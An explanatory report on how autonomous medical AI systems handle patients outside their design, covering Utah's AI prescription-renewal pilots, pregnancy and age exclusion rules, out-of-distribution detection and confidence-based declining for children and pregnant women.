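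| Company | What the AI does | Age rule | Pregnancy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health | Starts treatment for acne | Blocks or refers anyone under 18 | Blocks or refers anyone pregnant or breastfeeding |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric medicines | None in the state's summary | Refers immediately |
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 common medicines | None in the agreement | None in the agreement |

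Nolla's app is the most restrictive. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the app launched in September 2026 and uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose only among pre-approved treatments. These are all applied to the skin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid as examples, and adds severe acne, organ impairment and known contraindications to the reasons for blocking or referring a patient.

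The age limit excludes many of the people who want treatment, because acne is most common in teenagers. The pregnancy rule also excludes some women for whom the app had a suitable option, since doctors usually avoid tretinoin in pregnancy as a precaution but often recommend azelaic acid. These exclusions are reasonable because acne can generally wait for an appointment.

Nolla's severity limit is harder to apply than its age limit. No document records how bad a person's acne is, so it has to be scored. If the model scores it from the photographs, the rule is only as reliable as the model.

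Legion's system renews prescriptions for depression and anxiety. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary, it immediately refers patients for reasons including pregnancy, suicidal thoughts, signs of mania and severe side effects. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) describes the pregnancy trigger in the agreement as "pregnancy-related status changes". That wording leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers a woman who was already pregnant when she signed up, or one who has just started trying to conceive, so a programmer has to decide both cases before the rule can run.

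Legion also keeps some drugs, such as valproate, off its list for everyone. Valproate is a mood stabiliser and epilepsy medicine that can cause serious birth defects. Excluding it for everyone protects patients who do not know they are pregnant, whom a rule about pregnancy would miss.

A referral can take time, too. TechRepublic reports that urgent cases are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, or three working days if each has eight hours. Some antidepressants cause withdrawal symptoms within days of the last dose, so a patient who asks for a renewal with one tablet left could become ill while she waits.

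Doctronic has the widest scope. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers 192 medicines for conditions from asthma to high blood pressure. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. It sets out eight steps for assessing a patient, in which the software confirms the medicine and dose, the reason for taking it, how well it works, any side effects, interactions with other medicines, recent changes in health, allergies, and symptoms.

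The software must refer a case to a physician if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or the patient may be having a complication from the medicine. Neither the eight steps nor the reasons for referral include age or pregnancy. The word "pregnancy" occurs once in the document, in the list of medicines, as a reason for taking folic acid.

Doctronic's software may still ask about pregnancy, because the agreement requires it to follow clinical guidelines and a sound guideline for a blood pressure drug would cover pregnancy. But outsiders cannot check a rule that is not in the published text, and the state has nothing specific to audit. The omission also fits poorly with the office's explanation in *Frequently Asked Questions* that exclusions go into each agreement so that nobody has to rely on judgement in the moment. The contract changes the office lists there remove two medicines,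 butalbital and flecainide, and tighten the condition for reducing physician review, but they do not address age or pregnancy.

Doctronic's identity check probably keeps most children out. The name on the pill bottle must match the account holder's verified identity, so a parent could not renew a child's inhaler. A 16-year-old with a driving licence might pass, and some of the antidepressants on the list carry a US warning about suicidal thoughts in teenagers. An age limit would be easy to add, since an identity check normally includes a date of birth.

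### One lisinopril renewal

Thirteen of the 192 entries on Doctronic's list contain an ACE inhibitor, such as lisinopril, or an angiotensin receptor blocker, such as losartan. Both are common types of blood pressure medicine. Their US labels carry a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, that the drugs can injure or kill a developing fetus and that a patient who learns she is pregnant should stop taking them as soon as possible. The evidence of harm is clearest for the second and third trimesters.

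Suppose a 34-year-old woman takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. She is eight weeks pregnant, but her periods are irregular and she has not noticed. Under the published protocol, her renewal would go roughly like this:

1. She creates an account, and an outside company verifies her identity.
2. She photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the medicine and dose from the label and matches the name to her identity.
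3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions, to see whether a doctor has changed her dose. Nobody has. The record might also show that she stopped collecting birth control pills in the spring, but the protocol does not tell the software to look for that.
4. The software works through the eight assessment steps. She mentions that she feels tired and slightly sick. She reports no new medical events, which is true as far as she knows.
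5. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If it takes the tiredness and nausea for side effects of lisinopril, it refers her to a physician, which is the right outcome for the wrong reason. Otherwise it approves the renewal.
6. The pharmacy receives a prescription marked as coming from an AI. The pharmacist can send it to a Doctronic physician but has no particular reason to.

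The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) assured the state's doctors that, in the pilot's first phase, a physician also approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. That physician would read the same answers and could easily miss the pregnancy too.

The agreement allows refills of 30, 60 or 90 days. With a 90-day supply, she could keep taking lisinopril until almost 21 weeks, well into the second trimester. A 30-day supply would run out at about 12 weeks, when she would be more likely to know she was pregnant and the software could ask again. Limiting these 13 entries to 30 days for women who could become pregnant would reduce the harm from a missed pregnancy, though it would not identify any more of them. It would also mean three times as many requests as 90-day refills, and more occasions when patients could run out.

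A patient who doesn't know she is pregnant would say no if asked, so it would be better to ask when her last period began. A rule could require a home pregnancy test if it began more than five weeks ago. This would inconvenience many women with irregular periods, but a test costs little and takes a few minutes.

Now suppose the patient knows she is pregnant and tells the software. If it only refused the renewal, she would either go without treatment for her blood pressure or keep taking the lisinopril tablets she has left. Doctors often use labetalol or nifedipine for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and both are on Doctronic's list, but the agreement does not let the software switch her medicine. She needs a clinician soon, so the rule has to refer her as well as stop the renewal.

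The right rule also depends on the medicine. A pregnant woman with asthma should usually keep her albuterol inhaler, since a severe attack is dangerous for her and the fetus. A woman who takes levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid often needs a higher dose during pregnancy, so her old dose may be too low, but leaving her without any would be worse. A rule that blocked every renewal in pregnancy would be simple to program, but it would harm some of the patients it was meant to protect. For a list of 192 medicines, someone with clinical training has to decide how the system should handle renewals of each one during pregnancy.

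### How many pregnancies a question misses

Suppose 10,000 women of childbearing age ask an AI to renew a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy, and 2% of them are pregnant. Suppose also that the AI asks each woman whether she is pregnant, and that this identifies 85% of those who are pregnant.

- Pregnant: 10,000 × 0.02 = 200
- Caught by the question: 200 × 0.85 = 170
- Missed: 200 − 170 = 30

The rule worked as written in all 10,000 cases, stopping every patient who answered yes and no one else. The 30 patients it missed had all wrongly answered no, so improving the model would not reduce the number missed. Later audits would probably not find them either, because a wrong "no" looks the same in a patient's file as a correct one.

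Asking twice helps less than an 85% catch rate suggests. At that rate, a second question would miss only four or five of the remaining 30. But suppose 20 of the 30 do not know they are pregnant, and the other 10 misread the question or preferred not to say. Rewording the question might reach some of the 10, but the other 20 will answer no again. Catching those 20 takes different information, such as the date of a last period or a pregnancy test.

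The alternative is to send all 10,000 requests to a clinician. Suppose the original question also stops 1% of the 9,800 women who are not pregnant, because they are unsure or tap the wrong button. That makes 98 unnecessary referrals and 268 in total. Referring everyone would add another 9,732, or about 324 for each of the 30 missed pregnancies, and the clinicians would catch those pregnancies only if they asked something the software had not.

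Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on the medicine and on how long people wait for a clinician. Most doctors would want it for valproate. For a medicine with a small or doubtful risk, the delays could easily do more harm than the 30 misses.

### Conditions with no box to tick

Asking "do you have any rare conditions?" finds only the people who already have a diagnosis.

Phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour of the adrenal gland, shows how an eligibility rule can fail. The tumour releases adrenaline-like hormones that raise blood pressure, and until someone finds it, the patient appears to have ordinary high blood pressure. Doctronic's list includes several beta blockers, such as atenolol and propranolol, which can cause a dangerous surge in blood pressure in a person with this tumour if taken without another drug to protect the blood vessels. A rule that excluded people with phaeochromocytoma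 would be medically correct but would not protect a patient who did not know about the tumour.

A patient with a rare disease may have symptoms that hint at it, such as bouts of sweating, headache and a pounding heart. A developer could write a rule for that combination. But there are thousands of rare diseases, and many start with symptoms that far more often have a common cause. If every headache led to a referral, clinicians would again be handling most of the requests.

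The eye exam has the same weakness. The FDA announcement excludes people with a retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein in the retina), but a patient may not know about the blockage until someone examines the eye. As a partial remedy, the announcement says patients still need a complete eye examination at 40, at 60, and whenever they have symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters. These examinations do not depend on anyone suspecting a particular disease, so they can find conditions the software was not designed to detect. But the routine ones are 20 years apart, so a disease that begins at 42 without symptoms could go unnoticed for a long time.

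### Whether to require the patient's records

Medical records could correct some of the wrong answers. Critics of the Doctronic pilot have argued that the AI should not renew a prescription without seeing the patient's health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined this question in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026).

The memorandum makes a good case for access to full health records. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient received, while a full record may also contain test results, blood pressure readings, allergies, hospital discharge notes and diagnoses that the patient did not think to mention. The memorandum gives a recent pregnancy as one example. The office also accepts that this information matters most for long-term conditions, which Doctronic's patients have. An emergency doctor without records can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may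 remember her, but a text conversation with software offers neither an examination nor that familiarity.

One argument against a requirement is that ordinary care often doesn't meet it. Covering doctors approve queues of refill requests after a brief look. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill, of 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. A strict rule could also exclude the people who most need easier access to medicines. The office cites estimates that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that about 125,000 US deaths a year are linked to people not taking their medicines as prescribed.

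The estimate of deaths covers every reason for missing medicines, including cost and forgetting, and does not show how many deaths an AI could prevent. The 22.1% figure overstates how many people a records requirement would shut out, because even the strictest option in the memorandum offers patients without accessible records a free telehealth appointment instead.

The office considered three options:

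- **A hard requirement.** The AI may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's record or the patient agrees to the telehealth appointment.
- **Encouragement.** The AI recommends sharing records or booking the appointment. A patient who declines gives a reason and can still get the renewal.
- **No change.**

It recommended encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring them to. It argued mainly that a requirement would add little safety, because the list of medicines already leaves out those for which records matter most and physicians were still reviewing every renewal at the time. It also expected the reasons patients gave for declining to be useful for policy.

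The argument about the medicines is weaker than it looks, because the office was in effect asking for part of the health record for some of them. The memorandum proposes that Doctronic should have current laboratory results on file before it releases some refills of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also names metformin, and blood pressure drugs that leave the body through the kidneys, as medicines for which a recent kidney test is relevant. Metformin and lisinopril, one of those blood pressure drugs, are both on the list.

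Setting requirements for each medicine seems better than applying the same ones to all 192, because a blood thinner needs a record check and an antihistamine for hay fever hardly does. The memorandum mentions that a record can reveal pregnancy, but it proposes no extra check for ACE inhibitors or angiotensin receptor blockers.

Access to her medical record would only sometimes help the woman taking lisinopril. If she had already seen an obstetrician but forgot to mention her pregnancy, a shared record could stop the renewal, provided the obstetrician's system was connected and up to date. Under the recommended option, though, she could decline to share her record and still get the tablets. If she did not yet know she was pregnant, her record would not show it either. In that case, a question about her last period, followed by a home test, would protect her better than any of the three options.

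## Detecting unfamiliar patients from their data

An eligibility rule works only if someone has recorded the patient's age or pregnancy correctly. When the record is blank or wrong, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can still score how much the X-ray, blood results or other inputs differ from the training data and flag high scores. It works very well on obvious mistakes, such as a spine scan sent to a program that reads brain scans. It is much worse at detecting children and unfamiliar diagnoses, and pregnancy often leaves no sign in the input.

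### From an X-ray to a flag

In a chest X-ray classifier, detection goes roughly like this:

1. The X-ray enters the network as a grid of pixel brightnesses.
2. The network reduces the grid to a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called features, which summarise the patterns it learned in training.
3. The last layer turns the features into a raw score, or logit, for each diagnosis, and then into probabilities.
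4. A formula turns the features, logits or probabilities into one unfamiliarity score.
5. The software compares that score with a threshold.
6. If the score is above the threshold, the software flags the case and withholds the result.

Developers can often add steps 4 to 6 to a finished model without retraining it, which helps when a regulator has authorised that exact model. (With a language model, they can also simply ask whether a case is beyond it.)

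A developer can choose the threshold using only data from familiar patients. For example, they could score 1,000 adult X-rays kept out of training and set the threshold so that 50 of them score above it, for a false alarm rate of about 5%. But measuring how many children would score above it requires children's X-rays.

### Four unfamiliarity scores

The simplest score uses the highest class probability. If *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the logits, the probability of diagnosis *c* is

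*p*(*c*) = exp(*z*_c) / Σ exp(*z*_j)

and the unfamiliarity score is 1 − max *p*(*c*). The idea is that a network will spread its probability over several answers when a case is strange. Often it doesn't, because these probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12 and 9 give the first diagnosis a 95% probability, and so do logits of 3 and 0.

The energy score keeps the information that the probabilities lose:

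*E* = −log Σ exp(*z*_j)

The energy is about −12.05 for logits of 12 and 9, and about −3.05 for logits of 3 and 0. Higher energy indicates a less familiar patient. In the second case, the patterns the network associates with each diagnosis are weak, even though one is still clearly stronger than the other.

Mahalanobis distance works on the features instead. If *f* is the patient's list of features, *μ* is the average list in the training data, and *S* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together, then

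*D* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

Suppose two features each have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise together. Patients at (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second patient's is much larger because a high first feature rarely occurs with a low second one, even though neither value is strange by itself. A common variant measures the distance to the average of each diagnosis and takes the smallest.

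The last score is the distance to the nearest training cases:

*d* = ‖*f* − *f*₍k₎‖

where *f*₍k₎ is the *k*-th closest training case. Suppose half the training X-rays show patients standing and half show patients lying in bed, so the features form two separate clusters. The overall average falls in the empty space between them, and a single Mahalanobis distance would treat a patient there as typical. The nearest-neighbour distance would be large. Using the tenth nearest case instead of the first means that one stray baby in an adult training set does not make all babies look familiar.

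Developers can combine scores. The chest X-ray classifier in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* uses highest probability, energy, Mahalanobis distance and a fourth measure, partly to catch limb X-rays uploaded by mistake.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Researchers usually report two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar patient gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100% and a coin toss 50%. The other measure is the false alarm rate at 95% detection. The researchers lower the threshold until the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar patients, then count the share of familiar patients it also flags. A detector that flagged people at random would have a false alarm rate of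 95%. (Some papers swap the roles of the two groups, so it is worth checking the definition.)

The usefulness of a flag depends on how many unfamiliar patients a clinic sees, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients come from a population missing from the training data, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 90 unfamiliar patients and 495 familiar ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

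- Found: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Missed: 100 − 90 = 10
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- Share of flags that are right: 90 / (90 + 495) = 15%

If each flag sends the patient to a clinician, the clinic does 585 extra reviews to find 90 people. Flags are more likely to be right when the absent population is a larger share of patients. If it made up 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, the same detector would find 900 of them with 450 false alarms, and two-thirds of the flags would be right.

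### Tests on children and unseen diagnoses

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 274 MRI scans to sort adult brain tumours into two grades. They added a detector that estimates how common a scan's features are among the training cases. They used 155 other adult tumour scans as the familiar group, including 80 from a Swiss hospital that had supplied no training scans. They compared these with several unfamiliar groups, including 99 scans of children with brain tumours.

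| Unfamiliar scans | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Abdomen or lower spine | 100% | 0% |
| Head CT instead of MRI | 99% | 4% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 85% | 54% |
| Children's brain tumours | 81% | 72% |
| After epilepsy surgery | 67% | 72% |
| Healthy adults | 63% | 84% |
| Brain tumours in sub-Saharan Africa | 60% | 85% |
| Stroke | 59% | 83% |

The detector flagged every scan of the wrong organ but was only slightly better than chance at detecting strokes, possibly because a stroke changes part of the brain and leaves the rest looking normal. Any stroke scan it missed would be labelled as one of the two tumour grades.

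Despite its AUROC of 81% for children, this detector would flag about 7,090 adults among the 10,000 patients above if its threshold were set to catch 95 of the 100 children. Only 1.3% of its flags would be correct, and the system would hand over nearly three quarters of these patients.

The best score also differed between tests. Across all the unfamiliar brain-scan groups, highest class probability had an AUROC of 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss, and Mahalanobis distance had 81%. When Lotfi and colleagues tested the same two scores on a network that recognises abdominal organs on small CT images, the order reversed, with 86% for highest probability and 65% for Mahalanobis distance. A developer therefore cannot pick a score from a published ranking and expect it to suit a different model.

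Results for chest X-rays look better until false alarms are counted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), by a team from the FDA and two universities, describes a network trained to separate healthy from abnormal X-rays in a mostly adult collection. The team compared each new image's features with the training average and flagged any image whose score was more than three standard deviations from the usual one. The detector flagged 85.4% of children's X-rays and 14.9% of adults'. Among the 10,000 patients, it would find 85 children and raise about 1,475 false alarms, so one flag in 18 would be correct.

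The three-standard-deviation threshold flagged roughly fifty times as many adults as the approximately 0.3% expected if the scores had followed a bell curve. This is a good reason to set thresholds by counting how many real patients they flag.

It is also unclear whether the detector was responding to age. Zamzmi and colleagues found that it also flagged 85.2% of X-rays from a Spanish hospital's general collection. The children's X-rays came from a separate collection too, so the detector may have picked up differences in equipment or image processing. The researchers caution that the method can show that something has changed, but not what. A fairer test would use X-rays of children and adults from the same hospital, taken on the same machines. The brain-scan experiment partly guards against this problem by counting the Swiss adults as familiar, but its children's scans still came from a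 different collection.

Unfamiliar patients have been harder to detect in hospital records than in images. *Trust Issues* (2020) left clinically relevant groups, such as planned admissions, out of the training data and tested whether various methods flagged them. Every method failed on every group except newborns in one database, whose measurements differed most from everyone else's. Later methods did not obviously solve this. In *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on intensive-care records, a method called the energy score wrongly flagged 78% to 95% of familiar patients across six tests when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones, so in the worst test it did no better than flagging patients at random.

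### When the input holds no sign of the difference

Newborns are easy to detect because they differ from adults in almost every way. But a fifteen-year-old's chest X-ray can be nearly identical to an adult's, and when the two look the same, no score computed from the image can tell them apart.

Pregnancy is harder still to detect, because many inputs show no sign of it and the record may not mention it. *Association of Pregnancy Documentation with Radiological Imaging in the Emergency Department* (Campbell, Knies and colleagues, 2026) is a retrospective study of 4,597 emergency visits by women who were at least six weeks pregnant and later gave birth. For 273 visits (5.9%), the researchers found no diagnosis code, note or pregnancy test showing the pregnancy. The women had an X-ray or CT scan of the chest, abdomen or spine in 11.0% of those visits, compared with 3.4% of visits where the pregnancy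 was on record.

Staff may have known about some of these pregnancies and recorded them somewhere the researchers did not search. The study also cannot show that missing records caused the extra scans. But software that reads only the coded record would miss a pregnancy mentioned only in conversation, just as it would miss one nobody knew about.

Records can also lag by months. *Identifying Pregnancies in Population‐Based Data Sources* covers about 2.7 million pregnancies in ten European data sources. The median pregnancy first appeared on day 47 in the quickest source and on day 280 in the slowest. A detector that relied on the slowest source would usually identify a pregnancy only around the due date.

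A rare disease may appear as an unusual combination of familiar findings, such as the headaches, sweating and pounding heart caused by phaeochromocytoma, an adrenal tumour. Mahalanobis distance can detect an odd pair of findings, as in the example with two correlated features. But a record with 200 possible findings has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three, and no training set covers them all. Many ordinary patients will have some combination missing from the training data, so a detector sensitive enough to catch the tumour would probably flag many of them too.

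### Unfamiliar patients whom the model handles well

A model may still be right about a patient who is correctly flagged as unlike its training cases. In *VIDS-Seg*, Fischer and Özkan Elsen (2026) trained three kinds of model to trace the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, on ultrasounds of adults, then tested them on 5,796 images of children. They scored each tracing with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

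In all four age groups from 1 to 18, every model averaged above 0.90. In babies under one, all three averaged about 0.84 or 0.85, and their results varied much more between babies. A detector that flagged every child would have stopped 304 images of babies, but also 5,492 images from age groups that the models traced well. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024) likewise concluded in *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics* that a pneumonia classifier trained on 46,947 adult X-rays was useful in children.

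Missing an unfamiliar patient is more dangerous than flagging a familiar one. A creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL is worrying in a pregnant woman, but an out-of-distribution (OOD) score would not flag it because it is normal in other adults. Nor would the score flag her retinal photograph, even though the usual advice to come back in a year would be wrong for her.

Predicting where the model is wrong would be more useful, and Fischer and Özkan Elsen designed their own method to do that. They kept most of the network fixed but replaced its last layer with a range of possible last layers. A second, smaller network sets that range by comparing the new image's features with those of the training images. The software draws 20 last layers from the range and treats the pixels on which they disagree as uncertain.

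The researchers measured how well this map of uncertainty matched the actual errors, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The new method scored 0.52 on babies, compared with 0.39 for a group of ten separately trained networks and 0.11 for an older method. The researchers also used the tracings to estimate how much blood each baby's heart pumped per beat and to identify the babies with a low value. The AUROC, which measures how well a model separates sick babies from healthy ones, was 0.94 for the new method, 0.90 for the ten networks and 0.81 for the older method.

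The map shows which part of a tracing to distrust, which would help a cardiologist. An autonomous system needs a yes-or-no decision about the whole image, and the study did not measure how many babies' images such a decision would reject. Fischer and Özkan Elsen accept that the signal may not yet be good enough to use alone as an alert. They suggest adding a method such as conformal prediction, which turns scores into sets of answers with a chosen error rate, but note that this rate is not guaranteed for patients unlike those used to set the method up.

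### What a detector cannot learn from familiar patients

Most of these detectors learn only from familiar patients. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that no detector trained this way can come with a general guarantee. They extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

Suppose a share *α* of a clinic's patients is unfamiliar. A detector's risk is

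*R* = (1 − *α*) × *R*_in + *α* × *R*_out

where *R*_in is its error rate on familiar patients and *R*_out is the share of unfamiliar patients it lets through. (In the full theory, *R*_in also counts wrong diagnoses.) The method gets training cases from the familiar group only. OOD detection is learnable if some method gets ever closer to the lowest achievable risk as training cases accumulate, whichever familiar and unfamiliar groups it may face.

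A detector trained only on adult X-rays fails when some adults and teenagers have similar X-rays. Suppose 1% of adults and 40% of teenagers have a certain kind of X-ray. In a clinic with 9,900 adults and 100 teenagers, 99 adults and 40 teenagers have it, so letting those X-rays through causes fewer errors than flagging them. In a clinic with 9,000 adults and 1,000 teenagers, 90 adults and 400 teenagers have it, so flagging them causes fewer errors. A detector trained on the same adult X-rays would treat them the same way in both clinics, so it must make the worse choice in one of them. Training on more adult X-rays would not help, because they contain no information about the teenagers.

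Removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result for groups that never overlap, under three assumptions:

- The detector chooses from a set of rules of limited complexity (in technical terms, of finite VC dimension), as ordinary neural networks do.
- For every possible input, at least one rule in the set would flag it.
- The rules can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar.

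One way around the theorem is to have only finitely many possible inputs. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that this probably doesn't help in practice.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar cases in general, even if its rules can be of any complexity. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its cases, and an unfamiliar group could lie in any of them.

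Stronger assumptions about the unfamiliar group make guarantees possible. Suppose every unfamiliar patient lies more than a known distance *τ* from every familiar one. Suppose also that the software accepts a new patient only if a training case lies within *τ*. It will then never accept an unfamiliar patient, and its false alarms will become rarer as training cases fill in the gaps. This rule is the nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1 and a threshold of *τ*. Garov and Chaudhuri also proved positive results for groups that do not overlap when the density of at least one changes smoothly.

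The experiments are consistent with this. The detectors perfectly distinguished spine scans from brain scans, which differ greatly, but did poorly at distinguishing brain tumours in African patients from those in the training patients, which look much alike. The theorems do not rule out a good detector for one particular group, such as babies in a chest X-ray service, but they imply that its designers need to know something about babies' X-rays, from medical reasoning or real examples.

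### Estimating age or pregnancy and checking the record

When the developers know which group they are worried about, they can build a narrower check that estimates one characteristic, such as age, from the data and compares it with the record. If the record gives an age of 41 and the chest X-ray looks like a three-year-old's, someone has probably entered the wrong birth date or filed the image under the wrong patient. *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors* cites a misfiling rate of 0.075% for X-rays at one hospital. An age check would catch only the misfiled X-rays where the two patients' ages clearly differ.

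Models can already estimate children's ages from X-rays quite accurately. In *Predicting pediatric age from chest X-rays using deep learning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used 128,008 X-rays of children aged 0 to 16 from two hospitals in Shanghai. At the hospital they kept for testing, the average error was about 7 months overall, 1.3 months in babies under one, and 10 to 11 months in children aged 10 to 16. The network learned from the children's recorded ages, which are much easier to obtain than expert diagnoses.

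The check can also fail. This network was trained only on children, so it might well assign a child's age to an adult, and a hospital that treats all ages would need an estimator trained on all of them. Li and colleagues also excluded abnormal X-rays and children with growth disorders, though such patients are among those a hospital sees most. Disease can shift the estimate. In *Deep learning-based age estimation from chest X-rays indicates cardiovascular prognosis*, a network with an average error of 3.8 years judged patients with scarred lungs to be about 1.4 years older than they were. Errors of that size don't matter when the record is wrong by decades, but they make the estimate useless for deciding whether someone is 17 or 18. For that, the system needs a date of birth and an ordinary eligibility rule.

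Work on detecting pregnancy is less advanced. An abstract in *Poster Session 3* (2025) describes a model for recognising pregnancy from 3,581 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). About 47% were from pregnant women, a far higher share than most clinics would see. The researchers excluded women with existing heart disease or high blood pressure disorders of pregnancy, so they did not test the model on some of the women who most need protection. Wrist sensors are another possibility. In *The impact of healthy pregnancy on features of heart rate variability*, average heart rate was the most useful heart-rate measure for telling pregnant from non-pregnant women, but fever and anxiety also raise heart rate.

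Even a mediocre pregnancy detector might be useful, because its flags are easy to check. Suppose it caught 90% of pregnancies and wrongly flagged 5% of other women. Among 10,000 women of whom 200 were pregnant, it would find 180 and raise 490 false alarms. Only 27% of its flags would be right, but a home test could settle most of them. A general OOD flag doesn't show what is unusual about the patient, so a clinician has to work that out before deciding whether it matters.

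## Measuring confidence for groups with few patients

A system can decline any case where the probability it assigns to its top answer is too low. Nobody has to know that the patient is a child or pregnant. Unlike an OOD score, this probability is meant to estimate the chance that the answer is right. But developers can check the probabilities only on cases with known answers, and they have few or none for a population missing from the training data.

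### Calibration and the threshold for declining

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 10,000 answers at 90% confidence, about 9,000 should be correct.

Good calibration on average can hide a failure in a small group. Suppose a system is 90% confident about each of 10,000 patients, of whom 9,800 are adults and 200 are children. If it is right for 8,900 adults and 100 children, it is right for 90% of patients overall, so its calibration looks perfect even though it is right for only half of the children.

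Developers need to measure calibration separately for each group, and in more than one way. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports that the number of events matched the number predicted for Black, White, male and female patients. But the average gap between predicted and actual risk was somewhat larger for Black patients (0.015, against 0.008 to 0.012 for the others). The totals can match despite such gaps when predictions that are too high for some people cancel out predictions that are too low for others.

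The standard way to set a threshold is Chow's rule, from 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a declined case cost *c*. If the top answer has probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should decline when

*p* ≤ 1 − *c*

If declining is a fifth as bad as an error, *c* is 0.2 and the system should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether the probability is above the threshold, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. *c* depends on how long a declined patient waits and who decides instead.

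Chow's rule gives the lowest possible loss if the probabilities are right. In the example above, the system would answer for all 200 children because its stated confidence is 90%. It would make 100 errors, while declining all of them would be as bad as making 40. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes earlier research that found the same weakness and proposed a separate threshold for each diagnosis. Separate thresholds also suit an autonomous system, which should need more confidence to send someone home than to refer them.

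Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers the error rate among the cases the system answers, but the system then answers fewer cases. A clinic can choose a threshold from a curve that plots the error rate against the share of cases answered. The error rate can fall even when the system still misses many abnormal cases. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model that read images of the gut was right on 68% of all cases and on 85% of the quarter it was most confident about. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images, and the model still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter (a sensitivity of 61%).

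Letting a model decline uncertain cases can also exclude a whole kind of patient. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models* found that declining the least confident 30% of liver scans improved results largely by removing small tumours. Children's lung nodules are about half as wide as adults', so a nodule detector might reach a low error rate partly by declining most of the children.

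### When declining cases widens the gap between groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested how declining to make a prediction affects the group a model handles worst. They used five datasets in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. One had 156,848 chest X-rays, which the model had to check for fluid around the lung. Doctors often drain this fluid through a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

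The researchers trained ordinary models and had them decline a growing share of cases, starting with those they were least confident about. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Accuracy in the worst group fell steadily on one dataset, which contained photographs of faces. On three others, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half the cases. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups widened.

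Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. They proved that when margins follow one of a common class of symmetric distributions, such as a bell curve, declining more cases raises accuracy in groups where the model is right more than half the time and lowers it in groups where the model is right less than half the time.

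Suppose adults' margins average 1 and children's average −0.25, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the model answers every case, it is right for 84% of adults and 40% of children. If it declines every case with confidence below 1, it is right for 96% of the adults and 32% of the children it still answers for. Declining therefore makes its answers for children less reliable, even though wrong answers fall from about 600 to 227 per 1,000 children. They fall because the model now answers for only about 330 of those children.

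Few medical classifiers are wrong about most children. In several of the tests described earlier, though, adult tools had a sensitivity below 50%, meaning they were wrong about most of the children who had the disease. A higher confidence threshold could therefore make the answers a tool still gives about sick children less accurate.

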